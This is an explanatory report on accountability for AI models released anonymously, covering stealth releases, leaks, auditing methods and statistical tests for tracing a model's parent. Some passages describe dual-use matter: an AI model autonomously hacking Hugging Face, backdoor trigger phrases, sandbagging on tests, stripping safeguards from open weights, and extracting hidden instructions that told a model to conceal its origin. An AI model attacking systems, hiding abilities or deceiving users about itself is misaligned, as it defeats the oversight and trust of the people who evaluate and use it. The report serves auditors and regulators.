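# Accountability for powerful AI systems released by anonymous or pseudonymous developers

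## What accountability requires and how a developer can be missing

An anonymous AI release is a model or AI agent released to the public without its maker's name. (An agent is a system that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision, for example by browsing the web or writing and running code.) In a pseudonymous release, the maker uses an invented name. Most AI regulation assumes that each model comes from a known company that officials can question, give orders to, fine or take to court, but an anonymous release hides that company's identity.

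Some capable models appear online with no name attached, so a person who suspects that one is dangerous may not know whom to hold to account. In August 2026, for example, programmers took up Ox Alpha, a free model whose unnamed provider kept every prompt, as Constantin reported in *A free AI model is winning over developers* (2026). If Ox Alpha had proved dangerous, what they could have done would have depended on what they wanted. Someone who wants a model switched off may not need its maker's name, but someone who wants damages usually does.

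### Developers, operators and intermediaries

The developer is the person or organisation that trained or modified a model and released it. The operator is the person or organisation that runs a model or agent, and may not know the developer. For example, a student who downloads somebody else's model and uses it to run a chatbot on a website is an operator. An intermediary is a firm whose service a release depends on, such as a model host, cloud provider, payment firm, app store or search engine. OpenRouter, which passes users' requests on to many companies' models, is an intermediary. The firm states on its *Ox Alpha* (2026) page that it routes requests and is not the model's "developer, owner, or provider".

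A derived model is made by changing an existing model, for example by training it further (fine-tuning) or merging it with another. Whoever does this becomes a developer too. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration took this view in *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), which counts firms that fine-tune a model before deploying it as "downstream developers". According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety group Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, European practice makes a modifier the legal "provider" once the changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Responsibility is less clear below that threshold. The framework treats it as an open question who answers for a published model that someone later modifies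 to do harm, and knowing the name of everyone involved would not settle it.

NTIA concluded that both developers and operators should be accountable, noting that developers have privileged knowledge of their systems and may be best placed to manage certain risks. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, told NTIA that regulators should concentrate on operators, because operators make the decisions that matter most for society. That approach works well enough when a bank buys a known model and uses it to screen loans, but it works badly when the unnamed developer is also the operator, as with Ox Alpha, or when the fault lies in the training, which the operator never saw.

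### Hosted models and published weights

Training a model produces its weights, the numbers (also called parameters) that determine how it behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights on servers it controls, and users send requests through an app or an API, which lets other programs call the model. The developer can therefore shut the model down or repair a fault for all users at once.

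A model has open weights when its developer publishes the parameters for download, so that anyone can copy, run and change them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by over 100 experts from more than 30 countries, sets out seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to releases with weights, data and code all free to use. The most important change for accountability comes in the middle of that range, where the weights first become available to download. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models have "no undo button". Code and model-sharing platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which is a real barrier to casual misuse according to the Safety Report, but a determined person can still find a copy that someone stored or uploaded elsewhere.

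Users can also change their copies of a model, for example by training away its refusals. Tse and colleagues point out that only one capable team has to do this, because it can remove the safeguards and re-release the model for people with no technical skill. That team is then the developer of a derived model, and it has better reasons than the original developer to withhold its name.

Knowing who developed a model is separate from being able to control it. Meta has published the weights of its Llama models under its own name, so a court can find it. But Meta cannot recall the copies, and developers in its position cannot watch how people use their models or trace a given misuse to its source. If an unnamed company hosts its own model, the company can shut the service down quickly, and so can the firms that carry its traffic. Harm from that model is therefore easier to stop, even though nobody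 outside the company knows who runs it.

### Five functions of accountability

Accountability does at least five jobs: it obtains information, corrects faults, stops harm, punishes wrongdoing and compensates the injured. They make different demands.

Stopping harm is the least demanding part of accountability. If an intermediary can cut off the service, no one needs to know the developer's name or contact them. OpenRouter can delist a model, and a cloud provider can close an account without knowing who owns it. If the model's weights are open, these steps only slow the spread of copies.

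Obtaining information requires a party who can be reached and who knows what data went into the model, what the developer tested, and which problems it found but did not fix. A pseudonymous developer can answer these questions by email as fully as a listed company can, but its answers are less reliable because nobody can penalise it for a false one. Outsiders can learn a good deal by testing the model themselves, but testing does not recover the training records.

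Correcting a fault in a hosted model also requires being able to reach whoever holds the weights. If the weights are open, any competent person can publish a repaired version without knowing who made the original. But no one can make users switch to it, and the Safety Report notes that even the original developer cannot.

A court or regulator can punish a developer only if it can identify the person or company responsible and has power over them. A platform can ban an account, which hurts a developer who has built a following under it, but the developer can come back the next day under another account.

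Compensation also normally requires identifying the developer, because a court orders a particular defendant to pay. But an injured person might still be compensated if a court could take the money from assets whose owner is unknown, or if the law made another party pay.

These jobs also depend on one another. A company answers a regulator's letter promptly partly because ignoring it could lead to a fine. Without the possibility of punishment, information and correction rely on the developer's goodwill.

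### Five ways a developer can be missing

Companies sometimes make a stealth release, offering a model to the public under a code name and withholding their own name for a few days or weeks. The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi did this in March 2026 with Hunter Alpha. The company and the platform know whose model it is and where it runs, while users get only a code name and a short description, according to *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 (GeekPark).

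A lasting pseudonym is different because it gathers a reputation. A famous example from outside AI is Satoshi Nakamoto, the creator of Bitcoin, whose identity nobody has established. In *Ox Alpha*, a Hugging Face account named procrastiness reserved a page for a compressed version of that model in case its weights ever appeared, and invited people to follow the account for news. This is a weak example because the account had nothing to publish at that point, but it shows how a pseudonymous developer can seek followers, which are an asset it could later lose.

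A developer may also be identified but beyond the reach of enforcement. Meta's licence terms prohibited military use of its models, and Özcan and colleagues cite the models' alleged use for Chinese military purposes as evidence that such terms have little effect. Knowing who broke a licence is of limited help if the company cannot enforce it in the country where they work.

Other developers try to hide everything, including their names, locations and finances. The best-known case is ClothOff, a "nudify" service that uses AI to make fake nude images of real people.

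Finally, there may be no single maker. MJ Rathbun, an AI agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer programmer in February 2026, ran on one unnamed person's instructions and used models and agent software that other people had built. Even if every contributor were identified, it would still be unclear which of them made the thing that did the harm.

The table shows which requirements of accountability can still be met in each case if the model runs on servers. If the weights are public, the most anyone can do to stop harm is slow the spread of copies, and the most they can do to correct faults is offer a repaired version that users may ignore.

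| How the developer is missing | Obtain information | Correct faults | Stop harm | Punish | Compensate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company unnamed for a short time | Yes, through the platform | Yes | Yes | Yes, after a delay | Yes, after a delay |
| Lasting pseudonym with a reputation | If the developer chooses to answer | If the developer cares about its standing | Yes, through intermediaries | Bans and lost reputation only | Only voluntarily or from assets a court can reach |
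| Named but out of reach | Public documents, or voluntary answers | Only voluntarily | Yes, where intermediaries are within reach | Only through assets or travel within reach | Only from assets within reach |
| Hides everything | Only by testing the model | No | Yes, if an intermediary can be found and will act | No | Only from found assets or another party |
| Many contributors, no single maker | In fragments | Each contributor's own part | Yes, through the operator or its intermediaries | Only for a contributor's own conduct | Possible, but shares are hard to divide |

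When a developer is missing, stopping harm remains the most achievable part of accountability because intermediaries can act without the developer. Punishment and compensation are the first to fail, so an injured person may get a service taken down quickly and then wait a long time for anything else.

### Who stays anonymous

Anonymous releases at or near frontier scale (the size and ability of the leading models) have so far come from companies that later named themselves. Hunter Alpha had a trillion parameters, according to NDTV's *Mysterious 'Hunter Alpha' AI Goes Viral*. A news report carried by LexisNexis says it handled more than 160 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) before anyone knew whose it was. The same report says that Z.ai, then usually known as Zhipu, claimed another model, Pony Alpha, five days after it appeared. Z.ai claimed Ox Alpha after six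 days, according to dates from ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Confirms Ox Alpha as Its GLM-5.3-Flash Model* (2026) and OpenRouter. GeekPark's list for 2026 adds a model from Ant Group and a video model from Alibaba, and mentions that OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia had released models the same way. OpenRouter has since listed two more under the names MiniMax and Unbiased. Several of these models were lighter, faster versions rather than flagships.

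The pattern is mostly explained by money. According to the Safety Report, leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and a company that has spent that much needs customers. During the stealth period, it gets opinions unaffected by brand loyalty and publicity from people guessing who made the model, but it benefits from these only once it identifies itself.

Lasting anonymity is found mainly among the makers of derived models, tools and agents, where costs are small and one person can do the work. According to Özcan and colleagues, Hugging Face held more than 200,000 text-generation models by July 2025, and people can upload there under a username. No one knows how many of those uploaders would be impossible to identify, so the evidence for this half of the pattern comes more from individual cases, such as ClothOff and MJ Rathbun, than from any count.

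Two models may be exceptions at the upper end. In July 2025 OpenRouter offered a model called Cypher Alpha and attributed it to Cypher Labs, which OpenRouter's *New Stealth Model* (2025) described as "a fictional provider". OpenRouter's *Cypher Alpha* listing still called it a "cloaked model" half a year later. Crouton Alpha appeared on OpenRouter's *Stealth* page on 3 November 2026 and had no named developer five days later, which is an ordinary delay. Neither model is known to be of frontier scale. OpenRouter could contact the provider in both cases, so they are closer to a long stealth release than to a release by a developer who hides everything.

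Leaks are a more serious challenge to the pattern, because they release a company's weights without its consent. In January 2024 an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a link to a model called Miqu. The Decoder reported that in most of the early community tests it matched or beat the best open model from Mistral, the French AI company, and that on one benchmark only OpenAI's GPT-4 did better. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then confirmed that Miqu was an old Mistral model, leaked by "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer, VentureBeat reported. A strong model had therefore spread anonymously, and its origin came out only because Mistral disclosed it. The case also complicates the definition of a developer, because Mistral trained the model but a customer's employee released it.

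*Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of ways to trace models, lists cyberattacks and careless or disloyal staff as ways private weights can escape. The Safety Report found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and none appears to have become public since. The closest case in 2026 involved a group in a private Discord chat that reportedly gained access to Mythos, a model Anthropic had restricted as too dangerous to release. Fortune (2026), relaying Bloomberg, described unauthorised access but did not mention copied weights.

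A frontier system can also act in public anonymously without having been released. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems, and days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried it out (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #78*, 2026). *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) dates the disclosure to 21 July. For those five days, the public knew about a capable attacker but not who operated it. OpenAI came forward, as did the companies behind the stealth releases. A thief with a copied frontier model would lack the reasons that led all of these companies to identify themselves, since the thief would have no customers to win and no investment to recover.

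## Testing a model when its maker cannot be asked

A company that releases a leading model under its own name usually publishes a report on its testing, and it can respond when an outsider finds a fault. An anonymous release comes with no safety report, no training record and no known developer to confirm a finding. Outsiders have to judge the model from its behaviour and, if they can get them, its files. A sensible order is to save the evidence, check the files for malicious code, measure what the model can do, test its safeguards, look for hidden behaviour, then decide how quickly anyone needs to act.

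### Saving the evidence

An anonymous model can change or disappear suddenly. Netcraft, a firm that tracks online fraud, reports in *Nobody Claimed Ox Alpha, So Its Impersonators Went Unchallenged* (2026) that Ox Alpha stopped working under its original listing when Z.ai claimed it on 26 August 2026. Z.ai published the weights under another name, but testers who had not saved their prompts and the model's answers had nothing to compare those weights with.

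If the weights are public, a tester should download every file and compute its hash, a short string calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single byte changes the hash, so two testers with matching hashes can be confident that they are examining the same model. A hash can't be used to tell who made the file or when it appeared, so the tester also needs copies of the listing page, the uploader's username and the upload history, and should give the hash to someone independent who can later vouch for the date.

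Testers have no file they can hash to identify a hosted model, so they have to record each prompt and answer, the settings, the time, and the service that carried the request. The provider can replace the model at any time without changing its name, so earlier results may no longer hold. Repeating a few fixed prompts every day gives some warning of a change.

Testers also need to be sure they have reached the right model. In the six days before Z.ai came forward, Netcraft counted 80 new web domains with "oxalpha" or "ox-alpha" in their names, and one of them was Google's top result for the model. Several of these sites passed users' prompts on to the real Ox Alpha and could read everything that passed through them. Such a site can also add its own instructions or substitute a cheaper model, and either would spoil a test.

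Testers should not collect certain kinds of evidence, including synthetic child sexual abuse material. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making it, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). Many countries make it a crime to produce or keep such images, even as evidence. A tester who suspects that a model produces them should save the model's listing and give it to the police or a child-protection hotline.

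### Checking the files for malicious code

A file of weights should contain only numbers, but some formats can carry programs too. Many older models use Python's pickle format, which can run commands as soon as someone loads the file. The newer safetensors format holds only numbers and a description of their layout. Some releases also include scripts that users must run to use the model, and these can do anything an ordinary program can.

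The tester should open the model's files on an isolated machine with no internet connection, passwords or private documents. Scanning software can find known kinds of malicious code, and the tester can watch what the files try to do when they load. A clean result lowers the risk but does not rule out a new method of attack. These checks also do not test the model's behaviour, and a model stored in harmless files can still write harmful code.

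A hosted model poses a different risk, because the tester's own material goes to an unknown provider. Netcraft advises firms to test such models under controlled conditions and keep their code in trusted systems. According to Tabbit's *X @winkey_h* (2026), OpenCode, a coding tool that offered Ox Alpha, advertised zero data retention. This contradicts Constantin's report that the provider kept every prompt, and testers had no way to check either statement.

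### Measuring what the model can do

Early scores for Ox Alpha show how easily a small test can mislead. On 21 August 2026, a day after the model appeared, the independent researcher Ben Davis reported that it had solved 8 of 10 tasks from DeepSWE, a coding benchmark. In *神秘AI模型编程测试超越GPT-5.6和Claude，技术特征指向智谱未发布新模型*, an article from the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn, 李 compared this 80% with 65% for Claude Fable 5, 62% for both GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, and 52% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but warned that the sample was small and that the models had not all had the same number of attempts.

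A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. If a model solves a proportion p of n tasks, a standard formula (the Wilson interval, with z = 1.96) is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For a score of 8 out of 10, the interval runs from about 49% to 94%. All four rivals' scores fall inside it, so Davis's ten tasks could not show that Ox Alpha was better than any of those models.

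The full benchmark has 113 tasks. According to the research group Epoch AI, its makers wrote the tasks from scratch so that models could not have memorised the answers, and each model on the leaderboard attempts the full set four times. Ox Alpha later scored about 63% on the 113 tasks, with an interval of roughly 54% to 71%.

Sources differ on where the 63% came from. Tosea's *How to Use GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026), a guide from a company that makes slide software, describes two full runs and credits Davis. Tabbit attributes a 63% result to a post on X by Wenqi/Kevin, also on 21 August, and says it covered a subset of undisclosed size. These may be separate tests. If the subset had 30 tasks, its interval would run from about 46% to 78%. Z.ai eventually published a score of 63.4%, which supports the lower figure, but testers could make that comparison only because the developer had come forward.

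Another independent tester gave Ox Alpha one attempt at each task in Terminal-Bench 3.0, which measures how well agents use a computer's command line. The model solved 18 of the 72 tasks that produced a valid result, or 25%. According to Terminal-Bench, the best score when the benchmark came out was 34.4%, which is within the uncertainty interval for Ox Alpha's score. The tester also published a record of every step the model took, so others can check the failures.

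| Test of Ox Alpha | Tasks solved | 95% interval | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, small sample | 8 of 10 (80%) | 49–94% | Very few tasks |
| DeepSWE, 113 tasks | About 71 (63%) | 54–71% | Accounts of the run differ |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 18 of 72 (25%) | 16–36% | One attempt per task |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 48 of 50 (96%) | 87–99% | The model may have memorised the tasks |
| LiveCodeBench, without tools | 49 of 175 (28%) | 22–35% | The model could not run or revise its code |

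The intervals account only for chance in the choice of tasks. 0dev's *Developer Reports Suspiciously High 96% Score for Ox Alpha* recounts that the developer who reported 96% on SWE-bench Verified Mini suspected the problems were in the model's training data. A training record might have shown whether they were. The 28% on LiveCodeBench, which Tabbit also lists, came from a set-up with no tools and a single reply to each problem, so it would be a poor guide to what the same model could do as an agent.

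None of these tests measured help with weapons or cyberattacks, which would matter more to a regulator, but the same arithmetic applies to tests that do. A tester should also run freely available models on the same tasks, because a dangerous ability that anyone can already download is less reason to act against one new release.

### Testing the safeguards

Testers begin with the model as released. They make harmful requests directly, then reword them, translate them and spread them over a long conversation. If a model refuses 300 such requests in a row, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, a service that received a million similar requests would give about 10,000 harmful answers. The estimate applies only to requests like those tested.

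When a hosted model refuses a request, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter around it. In 2025, the public research project SpeechMap got many error messages when it tested Alibaba's commercial Qwen-Max model. SpeechMap took them as a sign of a separate layer of censorship in the service, according to *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026), an article from the news site anoni.net. If a developer later publishes the weights, users can run the model without any such filter.

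When a model's weights are open, testers should remove the safeguards themselves and run the tests again. Casper and colleagues conclude that developers can only hope to make safeguards burdensome to remove, and Tse and colleagues warn that even harmless further training can accidentally weaken them. One of Alibaba's Qwen models censored its answers to 98 of 113 politically sensitive questions, but after the company Interpretic AI edited the weights, it censored only 4. Interpretic measured its own product and did not name the AI model that judged the answers. Still, a method that removes political refusals might also remove refusals to help with a weapon.

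It is harder to give a model knowledge it lacks than to remove its refusals. Casper and colleagues find that leaving whole fields of science out of the training data can protect a model more durably than teaching it to refuse, although one attempt at this did not work on OpenAI's gpt-oss. When testers don't know what the training data contained, they have to try to draw the knowledge out of the model. A serious attempt that fails is encouraging, but a better-funded team might succeed.

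### Looking for hidden behaviour

Some faults appear only under certain conditions. One way to find them is to give the model pairs of prompts that differ in a single respect and compare the answers.

The research firm CTGT used this method on Ox Alpha before Z.ai claimed the model. CTGT paired prompts on subjects politically sensitive in China with similar neutral ones and scored how much the answers differed. In an earlier study with 152 pairs, it had AI models from xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic judge the responses, according to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*. CTGT builds its own models from Chinese ones, so it has some commercial interest in finding censorship.

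Ox Alpha's average score was about a sixth of that of DeepSeek V4 Flash, the most censored model CTGT had tested. But seven topics accounted for 7.39 of its 7.42 average, and the other 68 pairs added almost nothing, according to figures that Foma (2026), an AI agent that publishes research notes, took from CTGT's write-up. On Xi Jinping and the government's legitimacy at home, CTGT could not statistically distinguish Ox Alpha from DeepSeek's model. The Next Web's *The stealth model that beat DeepSeek belongs to Zhipu* reports that Ox Alpha answered like an American model on Xinjiang and Taiwan, which Western audits almost always cover. An auditor who asked only about those two subjects would have missed the censorship.

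Ox Alpha refused a prompt about the dissident Liu Xiaobo, then answered it in full on a second attempt with identical settings. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so an auditor needs to ask each question many times and report how often the model refuses. CTGT's test could not show whether Z.ai had deliberately added the restrictions during training.

Paired prompts can also expose faults that no user would notice in a single answer. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), also from anoni.net, describes a test in which the company Hirundo had Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder write the same web service repeatedly, changing only the sentence that named the client. Hirundo then attacked the finished programs. At least one attack worked on 70% of the programs written for an American defence contractor and 59% of those written for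 a Chinese one, according to *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測*. Hirundo had picked this task out of eleven because it showed the clearest gap, so the difference probably overstates what a typical user would encounter. As of 1 November 2026, nobody outside the company was known to have repeated the test, and Hirundo could not say whether anyone had introduced the gap deliberately.

CTGT and Hirundo both had a good idea of what to vary, but a malicious developer could train a model to behave well until a prompt contains a secret phrase. Five words drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 give 10²⁰ possible phrases, and a tester trying a million a second would need about three million years to try them all. Ordinary testing cannot rule out such a trigger, so testers can only try likely ones, such as dates, company names and the wording of common tasks.

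Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is the opposite problem. A developer could train a model to fail dangerous-capability tests unless someone supplies a password, or a model might do badly when it recognises a test. Passing a test is therefore stronger evidence that a model has a capability than failing is that it lacks one. Testers can disguise their questions as everyday work. If they have the weights, they can also train the model briefly on a few correct answers, and a sudden jump in its score suggests that it already had the ability. Inflated results are the more likely problem in a stealth release, because the company wants good scores, while a developer hiding from regulators has more reason to make a model look weak.

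### What the weights add

CTGT's work shows how much testers can learn through an interface alone, but they are testing the whole service, including any filters and hidden instructions. Dejan's *Ox Alpha is GLM* describes extracting Ox Alpha's instructions by asking how many words the previous message contained and reading the model's written reasoning. Those instructions told the model not to reveal its origin, The Next Web reports, so its statements about itself were weak evidence. The provider of a hosted model can also see the test questions, train on them, or give a suspected tester a different model.

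Testers who hold the weights can keep one version of the model fixed, run it where the developer cannot watch, write their own instructions and examine its internal calculations. They can also change the model to test an explanation. Hirundo trained a version to forget the suspect behaviour and found that its main security gaps were no longer statistically significant. This work can be expensive. For example, the published version of Ox Alpha has 320 billion parameters, which take up about 640 gigabytes at two bytes each.

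### Deciding how urgent it is

Tse and colleagues separate "red lines" (outcomes nobody should accept) from "yellow lines" (early warnings). They judge how close a model is to either by considering where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do, and how well society could cope. They would set the warning levels lower for open-weight models, because nobody can add controls after release.

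How much evidence an action needs also depends on how much harm it would do if the alarm were false. A host can pause a service and restore it a few days later, so a pause needs less evidence than a criminal complaint. During its six anonymous days, Ox Alpha belonged under "test further" in the table below, because it was clearly a strong coding model and the published coding and censorship tests had not measured its most dangerous abilities.

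| Decision | What testers have found | If the model is hosted | If the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | Abilities similar to those of models already available, and no sign of harm | Save the evidence and repeat a few tests each week | Save the files and look out for modified versions |
| Test further | A worrying result from a small or unstable test, or no tests yet in a dangerous field | Run more tasks and ask a second team to repeat the result | Do the same, and test with the safeguards removed |
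| Warn and restrict | A serious fault or dangerous ability that a second team has reproduced | Tell the host and public safety testers privately, and keep the model out of sensitive work | Do the same, and ask hosts to pause downloads while the experts check |
| Act now | Malicious code in the files, people already suffering harm, or strong evidence that the model could help cause mass casualties | Ask the host to cut off access at once, alert the authorities, and continue testing afterwards | Ask hosts to remove the files at once, alert the authorities, and prepare defences against the copies that remain |

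## Tracing an unknown model to its source

Once outsiders have some idea of what an anonymous model can do, they usually want to know which model it is. If it is an altered copy of a known model, investigators can look up that model's weaknesses and licence and question the company behind it. Some developers mark their models before release to make them easier to trace. Without a mark, testers rely on fingerprints that nobody added deliberately, such as the way a model finishes a sentence or the numbers in its weights.

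A tester trying to identify an unknown model may want to know its family, its parent, or its operator. A family is a series of models that one developer builds from shared parts, such as Z.ai's GLM or Alibaba's Qwen. The parent is the particular model that somebody changed to make the unknown one. The operator is whoever is running it.

Suppose a hobbyist fine-tunes one of Meta's Llama models and a start-up offers the result on its website. The model's family and parent both trace back to Meta, and its operator is the start-up. Knowing all this still doesn't identify the hobbyist, who made the changes and may be the person most responsible for any harm.

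### Finding the family from token counts

Before a language model reads text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed list. Each developer tends to make its own list, so the same sentence can take 20 tokens in one company's models and 30 in another's. The differences are usually larger for long numbers, emoji and less common languages than for plain English. Most services charge by the token and report the count with every answer, so a tester can see it even when the provider hides everything else about the model.

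The reported count also includes any hidden instructions that the provider adds to each request. If a test prompt takes n tokens and the instructions take c, the service reports n + c. The instructions are normally the same for every request, so the tester can remove c by subtracting one prompt's reported count from another's.

In February 2026, a blogger used token counts to investigate Pony Alpha, an earlier stealth release from Z.ai. *Identifying Pony Alpha* (davedean, 2026) describes a short program that sent test prompts to the model and compared the token counts with those from known tokenizers. Developers usually keep a tokenizer for a long time, so the method identifies a "tokenizer family" and could not have shown whether Pony Alpha was GLM-4.8 or GLM-5.

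Developers who fine-tune an open-weight model normally keep its tokenizer, because the model was trained with it. An unknown model whose tokenizer matches GLM's could therefore be Z.ai's own or a version someone else made from a Z.ai model. To tell which, the tester needs evidence about the model itself.

### Testing for a parent

A provenance test is a statistical test of whether one model was derived from another. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents one for testers who can only send prompts and read the answers. Fine-tuning usually changes a model much less than training it from scratch would, so a derived model tends to keep much of its parent's behavior. The test uses one part of that behavior, the word a model produces next when given an unfinished sentence.

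The tester starts with many incomplete sentences, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile". Predictable ones like "To be or not to" are useless because almost every model would finish them the same way. The tester sends these T prompts to both the unknown model, g, and the suspected parent, f, and records only the first token of each answer. Both models should run with randomness turned off. If the service does not allow that, the tester can repeat each prompt and take the most common first token.

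The similarity of the two models, μ, is the share of prompts on which their first tokens match:

μ = (1/T) × Σ 1[f(xⱼ) = g(xⱼ)]

Here xⱼ is the j-th prompt, and the bracketed term counts as 1 if the tokens match and 0 if they don't.

This number is hard to interpret without a comparison, because two models can agree often even when neither came from the other. Among the small models that Nikolić and colleagues studied, two base models agreed on 33% of prompts on average, but the medium and large versions of OpenAI's GPT-2, neither of which came from the other, agreed on 64%. The tester therefore also measures how often g agrees with several control models, which do similar work to f but are clearly not ancestors of g. The test counts f as the parent only if f agrees with g significantly more often than every control does.

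For example, say that an unknown model agrees with its suspected parent on 520 of 1,000 prompts (52%) and with the closest control on 440 (44%). The standard z-test for comparing two proportions divides the gap by the amount of random variation one would expect in it:

z = (μ − μ₁) ÷ √(2p(1 − p)/T)

μ₁ is the closest control's agreement rate, and p is the average of the two rates, or 0.48. The denominator is about 0.0223, so z = 0.08 ÷ 0.0223 ≈ 3.6. If both models really agreed with the unknown one equally often, a gap this large in the parent's favour would appear by chance about once in 6,000 tests (p-value ≈ 0.00017). With only 200 prompts, the same percentages would give a z of 1.6, just short of significance at the usual 5% level.

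Each extra control adds another chance of a misleading result, so Nikolić and colleagues apply the Holm–Bonferroni correction. With m controls, the tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, until the largest is compared with 0.05. All the p-values have to pass. The researchers' larger set of controls had 57 models, so the strictest threshold is 0.05/57, or about 0.0009. In the example, the closest control produces the largest p-value, 0.00017, which is below even that threshold, so the suspected parent passes.

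The formula treats the two agreement rates as independent, but they aren't quite, because both models answer the same prompts. An easy prompt tends to raise both rates, so the test is probably a little too cautious. A test based only on prompts where exactly one of the two models agreed with g would make better use of the data.

If the tester has no particular parent in mind, a second version of the method ranks all candidates and controls by their agreement with g. It stops without an answer if a control ranks first. Otherwise, it tests the leading candidate against all the rest.

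### How well the test works

Nikolić and colleagues tested the method on over 600 models from Hugging Face. One group had 10 well-known base models and 100 models derived from them, with between 1 and 4 billion parameters. The other group had smaller models, including 57 base models and 383 derived ones. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90–95% of the parents the test identified were correct (its precision), and it found the parents of 80–90% of the derived models (its recall). When the researchers started with one suspected parent, precision was close to 100%.

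Precision was about 95% with up to 1,000 prompts but fell with more, because the test became sensitive enough to detect resemblances between models that had no common ancestor. Such resemblances can arise when two developers train on similar data. The p-value accounts only for chance in the choice of prompts, so a tiny p-value can show that a resemblance is real without showing where it came from.

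The choice of controls matters just as much. When the researchers used only four random controls, precision fell to 55% in the group of larger models and to below 10% in the other group, which included specialised medical and coding models. Someone testing a coding model needs other coding models as controls, or they will mistake traits common to coding models for evidence of a shared origin.

These results are encouraging for small models, but even the largest of them had only about an eightieth as many parameters as Ox Alpha. The answer key is also imperfect, because the uploaders of some models in the second group had not stated the parent, and the researchers had to infer it from the model's name, its description or the similarity of its weights.

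### Looking for inherited mistakes

Scholars of old manuscripts identify which copy a scribe used by looking for shared errors, since two scribes are unlikely to make the same odd mistake independently. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) applied a similar idea to language models in *Stemma*.

Their method starts with 3,000 exam-style multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a public benchmark. It keeps a question only if the suspected parent gives a wrong answer, gives the same one when the options change order, and strongly prefers it to the alternatives. The answer must also be one that an unrelated model rarely chooses. The best 40 questions become the fingerprint. The tester asks the unknown model each question four times, with the options in a different order each time, and counts how many of the 160 answers match the parent's wrong answer.

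Carefully selected questions distinguish related models from unrelated ones much better than random questions do. On 40 random questions, a model related to Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B matched its answers on 32, and an unrelated model from the Qwen3 series matched them on 21. On 40 selected questions, the related model matched on 39 and the unrelated one on only 10.

The researchers tested 770 pairs drawn from 56 models with between 1.7 billion and 14 billion parameters. They set the threshold so that 1% of unrelated pairs would cause a false alarm, and the method found 87.8% of the related pairs. The next-token test of Nikolić and colleagues found 19.4% at the same false-alarm rate.

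That comparison puts the older test at a disadvantage. Half of the suspected parents were base models that received plain text, while many of the models under test received the same questions in a chat format. The change of format alone can alter a model's next word. When every model received plain text, Stemma found 89.8% of related pairs and the best rival method found 81.6%, though next-token agreement was slightly better than Stemma overall at ranking related pairs above unrelated ones. Stemma's main advantage is that it works better when the tester does not control how a service presents its prompts, which is the usual situation with an anonymous hosted model. In a second experiment with different hidden instructions and settings, Stemma found 93.5% of related pairs.

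But the tester needs the probabilities that the suspected parent gives to each answer to build the fingerprint. Anyone can calculate these for an open-weight model, but commercial services often withhold them. If someone stole a private model and altered it, the owner might be the only one able to run the test.

Zhang and colleagues warn against using their score as the sole basis for an accusation or enforcement. They estimated its 1% false-alarm rate from 672 unrelated pairs, so the estimate is based on six or seven errors.

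### Comparing the weights

When both models have open weights, the tester can compare the numbers directly. Nikolić and colleagues treated very similar weights as one sign of parentage when building their answer key. A simple way to measure the similarity is to take the same table of weights from each model, write each table out as one long list, and calculate the cosine similarity of the lists a and b:

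cos(a, b) = Σ aₖbₖ ÷ √(Σ aₖ² × Σ bₖ²)

A score of 1 means the two lists are the same apart from their scale, and a score near 0 means they have nothing in common. Developers normally start training from random numbers, so two separately trained models should score close to 0. For two tables of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, chance would typically produce a score about 1/4,096, or 0.00024, above or below 0.

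Suppose somebody fine-tunes one of the models, and the changes are 5% as large as the original weights and point in an unrelated direction. The score between the original and the copy is 1 ÷ √(1 + 0.05²), or about 0.999. Even if the changes were as large as the weights themselves, the score would be 0.71, still thousands of times larger than chance would produce. Real weights aren't perfectly random, so a careful tester would also compare some unrelated models, but those could score well above chance and still fall far below 0.71.

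The method works only if the two tables have the same shape. A developer can also rearrange a model's weights without changing its answers, and a tester has to undo that rearrangement before the comparison is meaningful. The method can't be used on a hosted model like Ox Alpha until the company publishes the weights.

### Searching through many candidates

A test that works well for checking one suspected parent can work badly for searching many candidates. Suppose a test detects the real parent 85% of the time and wrongly flags 1% of other models. If it is run on 600 candidates, one of which is the real parent, it will wrongly flag about six of the other 599 on average. Any given flagged model then has only about a 12% chance of being the parent (0.85 ÷ (0.85 + 5.99)).

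| Candidates searched | Expected true hits | Expected false hits | Share of hits that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 60 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 59% |
| 600 | 0.85 | 5.99 | 12% |
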